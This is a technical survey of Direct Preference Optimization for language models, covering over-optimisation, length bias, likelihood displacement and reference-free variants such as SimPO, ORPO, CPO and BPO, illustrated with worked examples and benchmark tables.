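| Nearly ignores C | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 1.39 |
| Nearly always writes C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.39 |

The example shows what the loss allows, which may differ from what training produces. A run that started from the reference model and processed both pairs together would leave the model unchanged, because the two gradients cancel.

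To see where training moves probability, the researchers built a small decision tree in which each path stands for an answer and each branch for a token. They trained a recurrent neural network on three demonstration paths and then on a single preference between two of them. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a substantial share of the probability moved to paths absent from the data, often to just a few of them. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings distributed this probability differently, as expected if many solutions fit equally well. The researchers deliberately used only one preference, far fewer than any real dataset contains, to exaggerate the effect.

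### Does a reward model remove the ambiguity?

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) state in Theorem 4.1 of *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy RLHF could produce from a preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but so do some policies that RLHF could never produce.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. If a reward function fits the preferences as well as possible, the best policy for it has an equivalent implicit reward and so reaches the lowest possible DPO loss. The same is true of policies that exploit a reward model's mistakes, so removing the reward model does not rule them out.

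Xu and colleagues use an example with three answers to show that DPO can produce a policy that RLHF cannot. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and C a probability of 0. The only label prefers A to B. The DPO loss is log(1 + (b/a)^β), where a and b are the policy's probabilities for A and B, and it falls to zero when b = 0. A policy with probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for A, B and C therefore minimises the loss, even though it gives C, which nobody graded, 90% of the time. The RLHF optimum keeps C's probability at zero whatever its reward.

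The counterexample depends on that zero, but a language model never assigns a probability of zero, because its last step, the softmax, converts finite scores into positive probabilities. Suppose the reference model instead gives C a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest equally between A and B. With β = 0.1, the policy that writes C 90% of the time has an implicit reward for C that is about 0.84 higher than for A. A separate reward model could also score C 0.84 above A and B far below both. It would fit the single label just as well, and RLHF would then produce the same policy.

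So the gap in Theorem 4.1 closes once every answer has a positive reference probability, at least for a policy that can express any distribution. Preference data don't determine C's score under either method. Gopalan and colleagues discuss a related counterexample and question whether DPO would ever output the bad policy that its loss allows.

In practice, PPO and DPO may still reach different solutions. The reward model used in PPO scores C directly, and that score may be reasonable if C resembles answers that people graded. PPO's KL penalty also applies to C once the policy starts generating it, whereas under DPO, C's probability changes only as a side effect of updates on A and B.

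Xu and colleagues tested this on small networks, using eight prompts with eight possible answers each and a dataset that covered only some of the prompt-answer pairs. DPO raised the probability of some poor answers that were missing from the data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored unseen answers too highly, but PPO with a KL penalty still found the best policy. Because the unseen answers had positive reference probabilities, the experiment supports the practical concern better than the counterexample does, though it is still a toy problem. The same researchers found that PPO outperformed DPO on competitive programming, but that comparison involves much more than coverage.

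### Length as a shortcut

The best-documented form of over-optimisation under DPO is longer answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on the Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. People only slightly preferred longer answers in both datasets. Chosen summaries averaged 37.9 tokens and rejected ones 35.2, and for dialogue the averages were 79.6 and 75.7. After DPO, answers were about twice as long on average, well outside the range of lengths in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still.

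Under-determination helps explain the jump. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length within the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers the trained policy wrote. Checking only the preference pairs would therefore not have revealed the problem.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens, and then repeat the DPO derivation. This adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the margin inside the loss. With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer starts with an extra margin of 0.5, which lowers the pair's initial gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.38. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.62. The policy therefore learns more from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

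The penalty controlled length well. Models trained with a small β and a penalty wrote answers as short as those from unpenalised training with β = 0.5, but had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. On dialogue, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. The penalised run kept improving for two epochs and ended with a higher win rate, at less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suspect that the early peak was partly an artefact of the judge, GPT-4, which tends to favour long answers.

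Rafailov and colleagues tried the length penalty with the 2.8B model in the larger experiment on Reddit summaries. Win rates still fell at high KL divergences, which suggests that length was not the whole problem, and they thought the penalty might even have made over-optimisation worse. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a length penalty removes one shortcut but leaves every other feature correlated with preferred answers available. Some later losses instead divide an answer's log-probability by its length, but they also drop the reference model, so they change more than verbosity.

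Length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward when the model was small or the KL constraint was tight. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, learns the simplest feature first.

### Why the training loss is a poor guide to stopping

It is hard to stop a DPO run at the point where quality peaks, because the metrics reported during training are poor guides to the quality of the answers. Across the Reddit runs, neither the loss nor the accuracy at ranking preference pairs was closely related to the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models were better at both. The correlation disappeared among models of the same size.

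Part of the reason is algebraic, since with a smaller β the policy has to move further from the reference model to reach the same loss. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) demonstrates this with pairs of runs that differed in β but had the same product of β and learning rate. On some datasets, the two losses came to match while the KL divergences still differed, so a developer watching only the loss could not tell which run had moved further. The match was less exact on Anthropic's noisier dialogue data, where validation losses differed by up to 0.03.

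Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested early stopping directly in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and compared them with their starting versions on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat instructions. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply for every base model. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was worse than the best one available. The win rate also peaked much later than in the Reddit experiments, so a peak at a quarter of an epoch is not a general rule.

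Their theoretical account is based on how well the data cover possible answers. For a single prompt, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is the sum over answers of π(y)² / π_data(y), where π_data is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. If a good policy always gives one answer, and that answer makes up 10% of the data, the coefficient is 1/0.1 = 10. DPO's guarantees depend on the highest coefficient of any policy, including one that always gives a one-in-a-million answer and so has a coefficient of a million. More cautious methods have guarantees that depend only on the good policy's coefficient. DPO's weak guarantee is consistent with the curves, though it doesn't prove that DPO will fail.

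Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, gives less weight to answers on which separately trained policies disagree. It splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. It then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives an answer, with some rescaling. If three policies give an unseen answer probabilities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.05, PEPO starts from 0.02, so a high probability that only one policy happens to give has little effect.

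PEPO's win rates rose and then levelled off, while DPO's fell. At each method's best epoch, PEPO beat the starting model 76.1% of the time with Llama 8B and 87.2% with Mistral 7B. The figures were 70.7% and 82.8% for χ²PO, which penalises large departures from the reference model more heavily than DPO does, and 69.7% and 72.4% for DPO with an added supervised loss. The proof for PEPO covers only problems small enough to list every answer in a table. PEPO produces a combination of several policies rather than one set of weights, so it suits the last stage of training but not a DPO stage before reinforcement learning.

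### What is known about reasoning data

All the curves so far come from summaries and chat, where a language model judges quality. The under-determination argument also applies to mathematics and code, since a dataset can cover only a tiny fraction of possible solutions, but the size of the effect and the timing of the peak may differ. For example, a judge's bias towards long answers does not affect accuracy on a mathematics test with known answers.

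The closest evidence from a large training run is in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Allen Institute for AI's open model family. For the reasoning models, the developers paired solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model with worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They trained for one epoch and treated the number of pairs as an important setting to tune, because early stopping had mattered for performance in experiments with the family's non-reasoning models. They chose the final checkpoints by benchmark scores rather than DPO loss.

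With that tuning, DPO brought large gains. These are scores for the non-reasoning versions before and after the DPO stage:

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 74.4 | 86.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 18.0 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 51.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 35.4 | 49.6 |

The small fall in the 7B model's programming score could be noise, or the best stopping point could differ between skills. Scores from before and after training are not enough to tell which, because over-optimisation is visible only in scores taken during training and after further training. A proper test would repeat the Reddit experiment at many values of β, measuring held-out accuracy instead of win rates.

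*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) varies the number of reasoning pairs. DPO improved on the base model with as few as 1,000 selected pairs, and 5,000 did about as well as the full set of 16,500, or better in some settings. The researchers picked the pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality, so the smaller sets were also of higher quality. The apparent early peak may therefore be due more to data quality than to stopping early.

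Accuracy can also improve while other aspects of a model's behaviour get worse. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), DPO on reasoning traces raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.1% to 86.6%, but the trained model acknowledged its errors less often. During the DPO stage, the OLMo 3 reasoning models lost 1.4 to 2.6 points on two tests of following precise instructions, although thousands of their training pairs used such prompts. A developer who stopped training at the highest mathematics score would not have noticed either change.

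## Why DPO can make correct solutions less likely

DPO can lower its loss while making the correct solution in a preference pair less likely. In the earlier worked example (β = 0.1), training moved the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers from −42 and −41 to −40 and −45. If it had moved them to −52 and −57 instead, the loss would have fallen by the same amount, because the gap between them would still be 5, but the chosen answer would have become less likely.

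| Policy's log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Implicit rewards | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40, −45 | +0.2, −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| −52, −57 | −1.0, −1.6 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

The loss is the same for both policies, but the second is e¹² ≈ 163,000 times less likely than the first to write the chosen solution, and e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times less likely than the reference model. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it *likelihood displacement* when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows that in a small Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogues, both answers could become less likely even as the gap between them widened.

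### How an upward push can end in a fall

Since every DPO update pushes the chosen answer up, it is not obvious why its probability should ever fall. The reason is that both answers depend on the same network weights. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step along g_w − g_l changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The first term is the direct upward push on the chosen answer, and the second is the side effect of pushing the rejected answer down. If the second term is larger, the chosen answer becomes less likely. With g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the chosen log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −3, so both answers become less likely even though the margin between them grows.

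Spillover is a particular worry in mathematics, where a right and a wrong solution may be almost the same text. "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5" differ only in their last token. The shared opening contributes equally to both log-probabilities, so it cancels out of the margin. If the policy became e¹⁰ times less likely to write "2 + 2 =", the loss would not change. Longer solutions also continue after the error, often in nearly the same words as the correct solution. Training that lowers the probability of the continuation after "5" can then also lower the probability of the similar continuation after "4".

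Pal and colleagues, who studied the problem in *Smaug* (2024), pointed to pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one answer into the other. Razin and colleagues tested this on two chat datasets. They sorted the pairs by similarity, trained models on subsets of 512 pairs and measured how far the chosen answers fell. Edit distance did not predict the fall. A measure based on the network's internal vectors did. If H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden vectors from which the network predicts each token of the chosen and rejected answers, the measure is

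CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This score is the spillover minus the direct push, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. Without exception, the likelihood of the chosen answers fell more in subsets with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. Chat datasets probably contain few near-copies like the "2 + 2" example, so the result doesn't settle whether edit distance is a useful warning for mathematics.

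### Where the probability goes

Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers, which made it easy to see where the lost probability went. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the tokens that gained most were variants such as "yes", so the change was harmless. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose.

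Simple geometry can produce the second result. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its hidden vector and a vector for that token. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 1) for "Yes", (−1, 1) for "No" and (−2, 0) for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which is (1, 1), the same as the vector for "Yes". Adding (1, 1) to the hidden vector raises the score of "Yes" by 2, leaves "No" unchanged and lowers "Never" by 2. If "No" starts with a probability of 80% and the other two with 10% each, "No" ends at 51.5%, "Yes" at 47.6% and "Never" at 0.9%.

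The same thing can happen with full-length answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although refusing was the only behaviour the data favoured. Reasoning pairs built with an answer key avoid the most obvious version of this problem because one solution is right and the other wrong, but the two solutions can still be very similar in every other respect.

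Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe another route, which they call the squeezing effect. Consider one position in a rejected solution, where the policy has four possible next tokens and training pushes down the one that the solution contains. Under the softmax, each other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most, and after rescaling it may be the only one that gains. One large step gives:

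| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| A good alternative | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Another alternative | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability could fall by at most 0.01, yet the good alternative's fell by 0.06. Where the chosen and rejected solutions first diverge, the upward push on the chosen token counteracts this. After that point, the two solutions have different preceding text, so only the downward push acts at each position of the rejected solution. The effect is worst when the rejected answer was already unlikely, as is common when another model wrote it. Pairs sampled from the policy itself are less affected.

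Ren and Sutherland checked this on Pythia and Qwen models trained on chat data. They tracked the chosen and rejected answers, paraphrases of both and several unrelated texts, and none became more likely during DPO. But the log-probability of the tokens the policy ranked first at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Those tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and the researchers suggest that concentrating probability on them could explain why some models start repeating phrases.

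They also tried the counterintuitive step of fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones would be less unlikely when DPO began. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to the ordinary one only 47% of the time before DPO, but 69% of the time after four epochs of DPO. Claude preferred it 60% of the time after four epochs.

### When a fall is expected

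Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, reply that some of the decline follows from the choice of reference model. If fine-tuning on the chosen answers has made the reference model's distribution match theirs, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref) over those answers is approximately

−KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

When the chosen answers follow the reference model's distribution, their average log ratio between the policy and the reference model is zero at the start of DPO and can't become positive, so any change in the policy's probabilities for those answers lowers it. For instance, suppose half the chosen answers to a prompt are A and half are B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy moves to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the average log ratio falls to −0.22, even if A is the better answer and the policy has improved.

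In their Reddit experiments, Rafailov and colleagues saw the same pattern, in which win rates first rose and then fell as the chosen summaries became less likely. A model can therefore improve for a while even as the likelihood of the chosen responses declines.

The argument is weaker for reasoning pairs sorted with an answer key. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and the chosen solutions are a random sample of its correct ones. A policy that wrote only correct solutions, in the same proportions, would make each of them five times as likely, and the average log ratio would rise by log 5 ≈ 1.6. The chosen solutions therefore need not become less likely. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions first brings the case closer to the one Rafailov and colleagues describe.

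Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, tested both starting points. Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem and 20 to each problem in MATH, and the researchers used the answer keys to pair right solutions with wrong ones. After one round of training, accuracy was as follows:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% |
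| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% |
| DPO with an added likelihood term | 73.1% | 17.7% |

On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely but still improved accuracy by about 6 points. When the researchers fine-tuned on the chosen solutions first, their likelihood fell more steeply during DPO, as predicted in the reply. But this time accuracy also fell, from 65.2% after fine-tuning to 60.3% after DPO, so a fall in likelihood may be harmful even when it is expected.

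### Telling a harmful fall from a harmless one

Lowering the probability of one correct solution is harmful if that probability goes to wrong solutions instead of other correct ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that such harm is more likely in mathematics because only a few of the possible responses are correct.

The most direct test is to sample solutions to held-out problems during training and check the answers. If the chosen solutions become less likely while held-out accuracy rises, there is little reason to intervene. The margin can't replace this test. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites experiments by Pollanen that varied β on logic tasks and found a correlation of −0.91 between a LLaMA model's margin and its reasoning ability, meaning that reasoning tended to be worse in runs with larger margins.

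Plotting the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately also helps. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. A developer who sees a fall after one epoch should therefore not expect it to reverse without a change to the training. But the absence of a fall is only weak evidence that training is working. In Pang and colleagues' DPO runs on MATH, the chosen solutions became slightly more likely, and accuracy still did not improve.

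Developers can also look for risky pairs before training, because computing the CHES score takes only one pass of the model over the dataset. The raw score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, so Razin and colleagues filtered their refusal data with a length-corrected version. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals, and it raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised term to the loss did. Discarding 95% of the data is a serious drawback if correct solutions are scarce.

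### Changing the loss

The other approach is to change the loss so that a lower probability for the chosen solution costs something. Write r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. Four such losses are:

- **DPO-Positive:** −log σ(r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w))
- **DPO with a likelihood term:** −log σ(r_w − r_l) − α · log π_θ(y_w|x) / |y_w|
- **Balanced preference optimisation (BPO):** −log σ(min(r_w, −α · r_l))
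- **Surgical Post-Training, basic version:** −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l)

All four give different losses to the two policies that DPO treats as equal. The figures below use λ = 1 for DPO-Positive, α = 1 and a 40-token solution for the likelihood term, and α = 0.3 for BPO.

| Loss | Policy at −40, −45 | Policy at −52, −57 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 1.44 | 1.74 |
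| BPO | 0.63 | 1.31 |
| Surgical Post-Training | 1.11 | 1.50 |

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty to DPO only when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that this penalty becomes substantial only when the chosen answer's probability is close to zero, and that rejected answers still have too much influence on training. The first objection matters less for long solutions, because a solution of several hundred tokens has a probability close to zero from the start, and the penalty depends on how far that probability has fallen relative to the reference model.

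Like ORPO, Pang and colleagues include a likelihood term in the loss. Theirs is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen solution, divided by the solution's length. This term keeps pushing the chosen solution's likelihood up with constant weight, whereas DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows. On GSM8K, adding it reversed the fall in the chosen solutions' likelihood and raised accuracy by 11.3 points over plain DPO. On MATH it gained 5.3 points over DPO, but only 0.9 points over supervised fine-tuning alone, which reached 16.8%. With 5,000 test problems, a 0.9-point difference could be noise.

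Pang and colleagues limit their claim to solutions sampled from the model being trained, which already have a reasonable probability. They don't know whether the supervised term is needed when another model wrote the solutions. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that a supervised term also largely suppressed the decline under a length-normalised form of DPO.

### BPO and the weight of seven problems

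In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that lowering a rejected solution's probability is easier than raising a correct one's, because almost any other token can serve as a replacement. Their loss therefore depends on whichever is going worse. For the policy at −52 and −57, the smaller of −1.0 and 0.48 is −1.0, so the update only pushes the chosen solution up. At −40 and −45, the smaller of 0.2 and 0.12 is 0.12, so the update only pushes the rejected solution down. If spillover from that update lowers the chosen solution too far, the next update pushes the chosen solution up again.

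Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 35.0% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks before it was trained on pairs of its own solutions to problems from a 57,000-problem collection. Training with DPO raised the average to 41.0%, DPO-Positive to 44.9% and BPO to 46.7%.

Much of BPO's average lead over DPO comes from about seven problems. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, BPO scored 30.0% and DPO 6.7%, or about nine problems against two. Because the average weights all five benchmarks equally, this difference accounts for 4.7 points of BPO's 5.7-point lead. On the other four benchmarks, BPO averaged 50.8% and DPO 49.6%. BPO also beat DPO on average with three other models, by 6.0 to 10.1 points, so its advantage is less likely to be due to chance alone.

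BPO's best result also used SLiC's hinge loss in place of DPO's logistic loss. With the logistic loss, BPO scored 44.5%, which beat DPO but not DPO-Positive. Claims for new variants generally warrant some caution. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed plain DPO after a statistical correction for testing so many.

### Correcting solutions instead of sampling new ones

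Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*, changed the data as well as the loss. They collected wrong solutions from Qwen3-8B and asked a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to correct the errors and leave the rest unchanged. They kept each wrong solution and its correction as a pair only if at least 40% of the corrected solution matched the original in order, which left about 4,000 pairs.

These pairs share a lot of text, like the "2 + 2" example. Under DPO, the upward and downward pushes on a shared opening cancel exactly, so nothing restores the opening if it has become less likely. Lin and Han's basic loss treats each solution as a separate yes-or-no classification. It pushes the correct solution up with weight σ(−r_w) and the incorrect one down with weight σ(r_l). Both weights are 0.5 at the start of training, so the pushes on shared text still cancel then. For the policy at −52 and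 −57, the upward weight is 0.73 and the downward weight is 0.17, so there is a strong net push towards restoring the shared text.

A second version subtracts a running average δ of the implicit rewards from both r_w and r_l. This keeps the gradient from fading as the rewards rise but weakens the safeguard, because if the implicit rewards of all answers fell by the same amount, δ would fall with them and the loss would return to its earlier value. That did not happen in Lin and Han's runs, where the chosen solutions gained more under this version than under the basic one.

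| Training on the corrected pairs | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 83.0 |
| SFT on the corrected solutions | 50.5 | 80.0 |
| DPO | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| Surgical Post-Training, basic | 51.5 | 85.8 |
| Surgical Post-Training, with δ | 52.1 | 84.8 |

DPO preserved the model's other abilities but barely improved its mathematics. Its implicit reward for the chosen solutions stopped growing while the reward for the rejected ones dropped sharply. Supervised fine-tuning achieved most of the mathematics gain but lowered instruction following by 3 points.

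Lin and Han also compared their method with DPO plus a supervised term, which is close to Pang and colleagues' approach. The differences on three mathematics competitions were 0.4 to 1.4 points, small enough to be noise. Lin and Han's method had a clearer lead in instruction following (84.1 against 81.5) and on questions about Connect Four positions (26.0 against 21.9).

The choice of data affected the mathematics scores more. With the δ version of the loss and 2,000 pairs, training on corrected solutions brought the average to 49.0. When Gemini wrote the chosen solutions from scratch instead, the average was 44.1, lower than before training.

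## Preference training without a reference model

DPO-Positive, BPO and the other corrected versions of the DPO loss still compare the policy's probability for each answer with a frozen reference model's. Reference-model-free losses score answers using only the policy's own probabilities, though an answer key can still be used to mark which answer in each pair is preferred.

### What takes the reference model's place

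Rearranging the DPO loss shows what the reference model contributes. Write Δ for the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss for a pair is then

−log σ(β · Δ_policy − β · Δ_ref)

The reference model's term in the DPO loss stays fixed during training, so it acts as a target margin for each pair of answers, as *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) points out. If the reference model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, the policy has to widen that gap. If it gives the rejected answer a higher probability, the target is negative, so a policy trained with DPO can meet it while still ranking the pair wrongly.

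Removing the reference model sets every target to zero. Three well-known losses do this and then add something else:

- **CPO** (contrastive preference optimisation): −log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)) − λ log π(y_w|x)
- **ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimisation): −log p_w − λ log σ(log(p_w / (1 − p_w)) − log(p_l / (1 − p_l)))
- **SimPO** (simple preference optimisation): −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

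In ORPO, p_w and p_l are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected answers. CPO is unrelated to the constrained preference optimisation of Yang and colleagues.

CPO and ORPO both include a likelihood term, like the one that Pang and colleagues added to DPO. This term keeps the policy close to the text in the dataset, which partly makes up for the lack of a frozen reference model. ORPO can start from a pretrained model without a separate fine-tuning stage, although Meng and colleagues got better results when they fine-tuned first.

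SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length and requires the chosen answer's score to exceed the rejected answer's by a constant margin γ, with no likelihood term. The division matters because a log-probability falls with every extra token. Two answers that both average −1.5 per token have totals of −150 at 100 tokens and −300 at 200. If people preferred the longer one, a loss based on totals would push the policy to close a gap of 150 that comes only from length. DPO largely avoids this because the reference model's log-probabilities also fall with length, so subtracting them cancels most of the effect.

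### One pair under four losses

In the pair from the DPO example, the policy log-probabilities are −40 for the chosen answer and −45 for the rejected one, and the reference values are −42 and −41. If the chosen answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one has 30, the policy's average log-probability per token is −2.0 for the chosen answer and −1.5 for the rejected one.

| Loss | Score of chosen | Score of rejected | Ranked higher | Preference part of the loss |
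|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.4 | chosen | 0.44 |
| CPO, β = 0.1 | −4.0 | −4.5 | chosen | 0.47 |
| ORPO | −1.85 | −1.25 | rejected | 1.04 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 0.5 | −4.0 | −3.0 | rejected | 1.70 |

For SimPO, the margin is −4.0 − (−3.0) − 0.5 = −1.5, and the loss is −log σ(−1.5) ≈ 1.70. The gradient weight is 0.82, compared with 0.35 under DPO, so SimPO gives much more weight to a pair that counts as mostly learned under DPO. The reference model averaged −2.10 on the chosen answer and −1.37 on the rejected one, so training has already narrowed the gap from 0.73 to 0.50. SimPO's loss is computed from the current gap, without comparing it with the gap at the start of training.

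Meng and colleagues argue that the average log-probability is the better score because it approximates the quantity that guides generation. Beam search, which looks for high-probability answers, commonly ranks candidates by this average. The argument is weaker for ordinary sampling, where the total probability determines how often an answer appears. In this example the policy is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely to generate the chosen answer as the rejected one, even though SimPO scores the chosen answer lower.

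Length normalisation also means that longer solutions need a larger total gap in log-probability before the gradient weight falls. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the weight falls to 0.5 when the chosen answer averages 0.25 more per token than the rejected one, which is a total gap of 5 for two 20-token answers and 250 for two 1,000-token solutions. If the long solutions share their first 900 tokens, the whole gap must come from the last 100, an average of 2.5 per token. SimPO therefore keeps updating the model on near-identical long solutions well after DPO's gradient would have faded.

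### SimPO's gains in chat

Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on prompts from UltraFeedback. In the "Base" setting they first fine-tuned the pretrained model on chat demonstrations. In the "Instruct" setting they started from the developers' own chat model, sampled five answers to each prompt from it, and used a small reward model to pick the best and the worst. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers:

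| Training | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, but CPO and ORPO did worse than DPO in every setting, so dropping the reference model does not by itself improve results. On Arena-Hard, SimPO led DPO by up to 7.5 points, but by only 1.2 points with Llama 3 Instruct, where the confidence intervals overlapped.

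Much of SimPO's performance seems to come from length normalisation. In the ablations, removing it cut SimPO's win rate with Mistral Base from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Setting γ to zero lowered the win rate less, to 16.8%. Meng and colleagues also added length normalisation to DPO. With Mistral Base, whose preference data had a strong length bias, DPO's win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0%, almost level with SimPO's. With Mistral Instruct, where chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths, it fell from 26.8% to 21.7%. SimPO's lead over DPO with Mistral Base, the largest of its four leads, could therefore come almost entirely from length normalisation, but the other three need a different explanation.

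SimPO also cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if the reference model's log-probabilities were computed separately from training. Tuning can take up the time saved per run, because SimPO has two settings to choose and DPO has one. In *IRPO*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted 18 combinations of SimPO's β and γ at 1.5 hours each, or 27 hours in total, while DPO needed three two-hour runs, or six hours.

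### Mathematics after chat training

The same models give a less favourable picture of SimPO on GSM8K:

| Training | Llama 3 Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Mistral Instruct | Mistral Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 68.7% | 46.3% | 40.5% | 28.1% |
| DPO | 49.8% | 38.7% | 40.3% | 21.8% |
| SimPO | 50.7% | 31.5% | 35.3% | 22.2% |
| CPO | 67.4% | 46.9% | 38.7% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 64.6% | 50.0% | 36.9% | 42.2% |

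DPO's frozen reference model did little to prevent losses with Llama 3 Instruct, where DPO lost 18.9 points and SimPO, which has no reference model, lost 18.0. It may have helped with Llama 3 Base, where SimPO lost about twice as much as DPO. CPO and ORPO, which also have no reference model, lost at most 4.1 points in any setting and gained in some. They differ from SimPO in having a likelihood term.

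Meng and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a likelihood term to SimPO and training Llama 3 Instruct on pairs ranked by a stronger reward model. GSM8K accuracy after training was 64.1% with the term and 55.7% without it. However, the term also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%, removing much of the gain in chat performance.

A smaller learning rate offered a better trade. After users reported the loss of mathematical ability, Meng and colleagues retrained Llama 3 Instruct at three learning rates and measured GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt:

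| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 78.5% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% |
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% |

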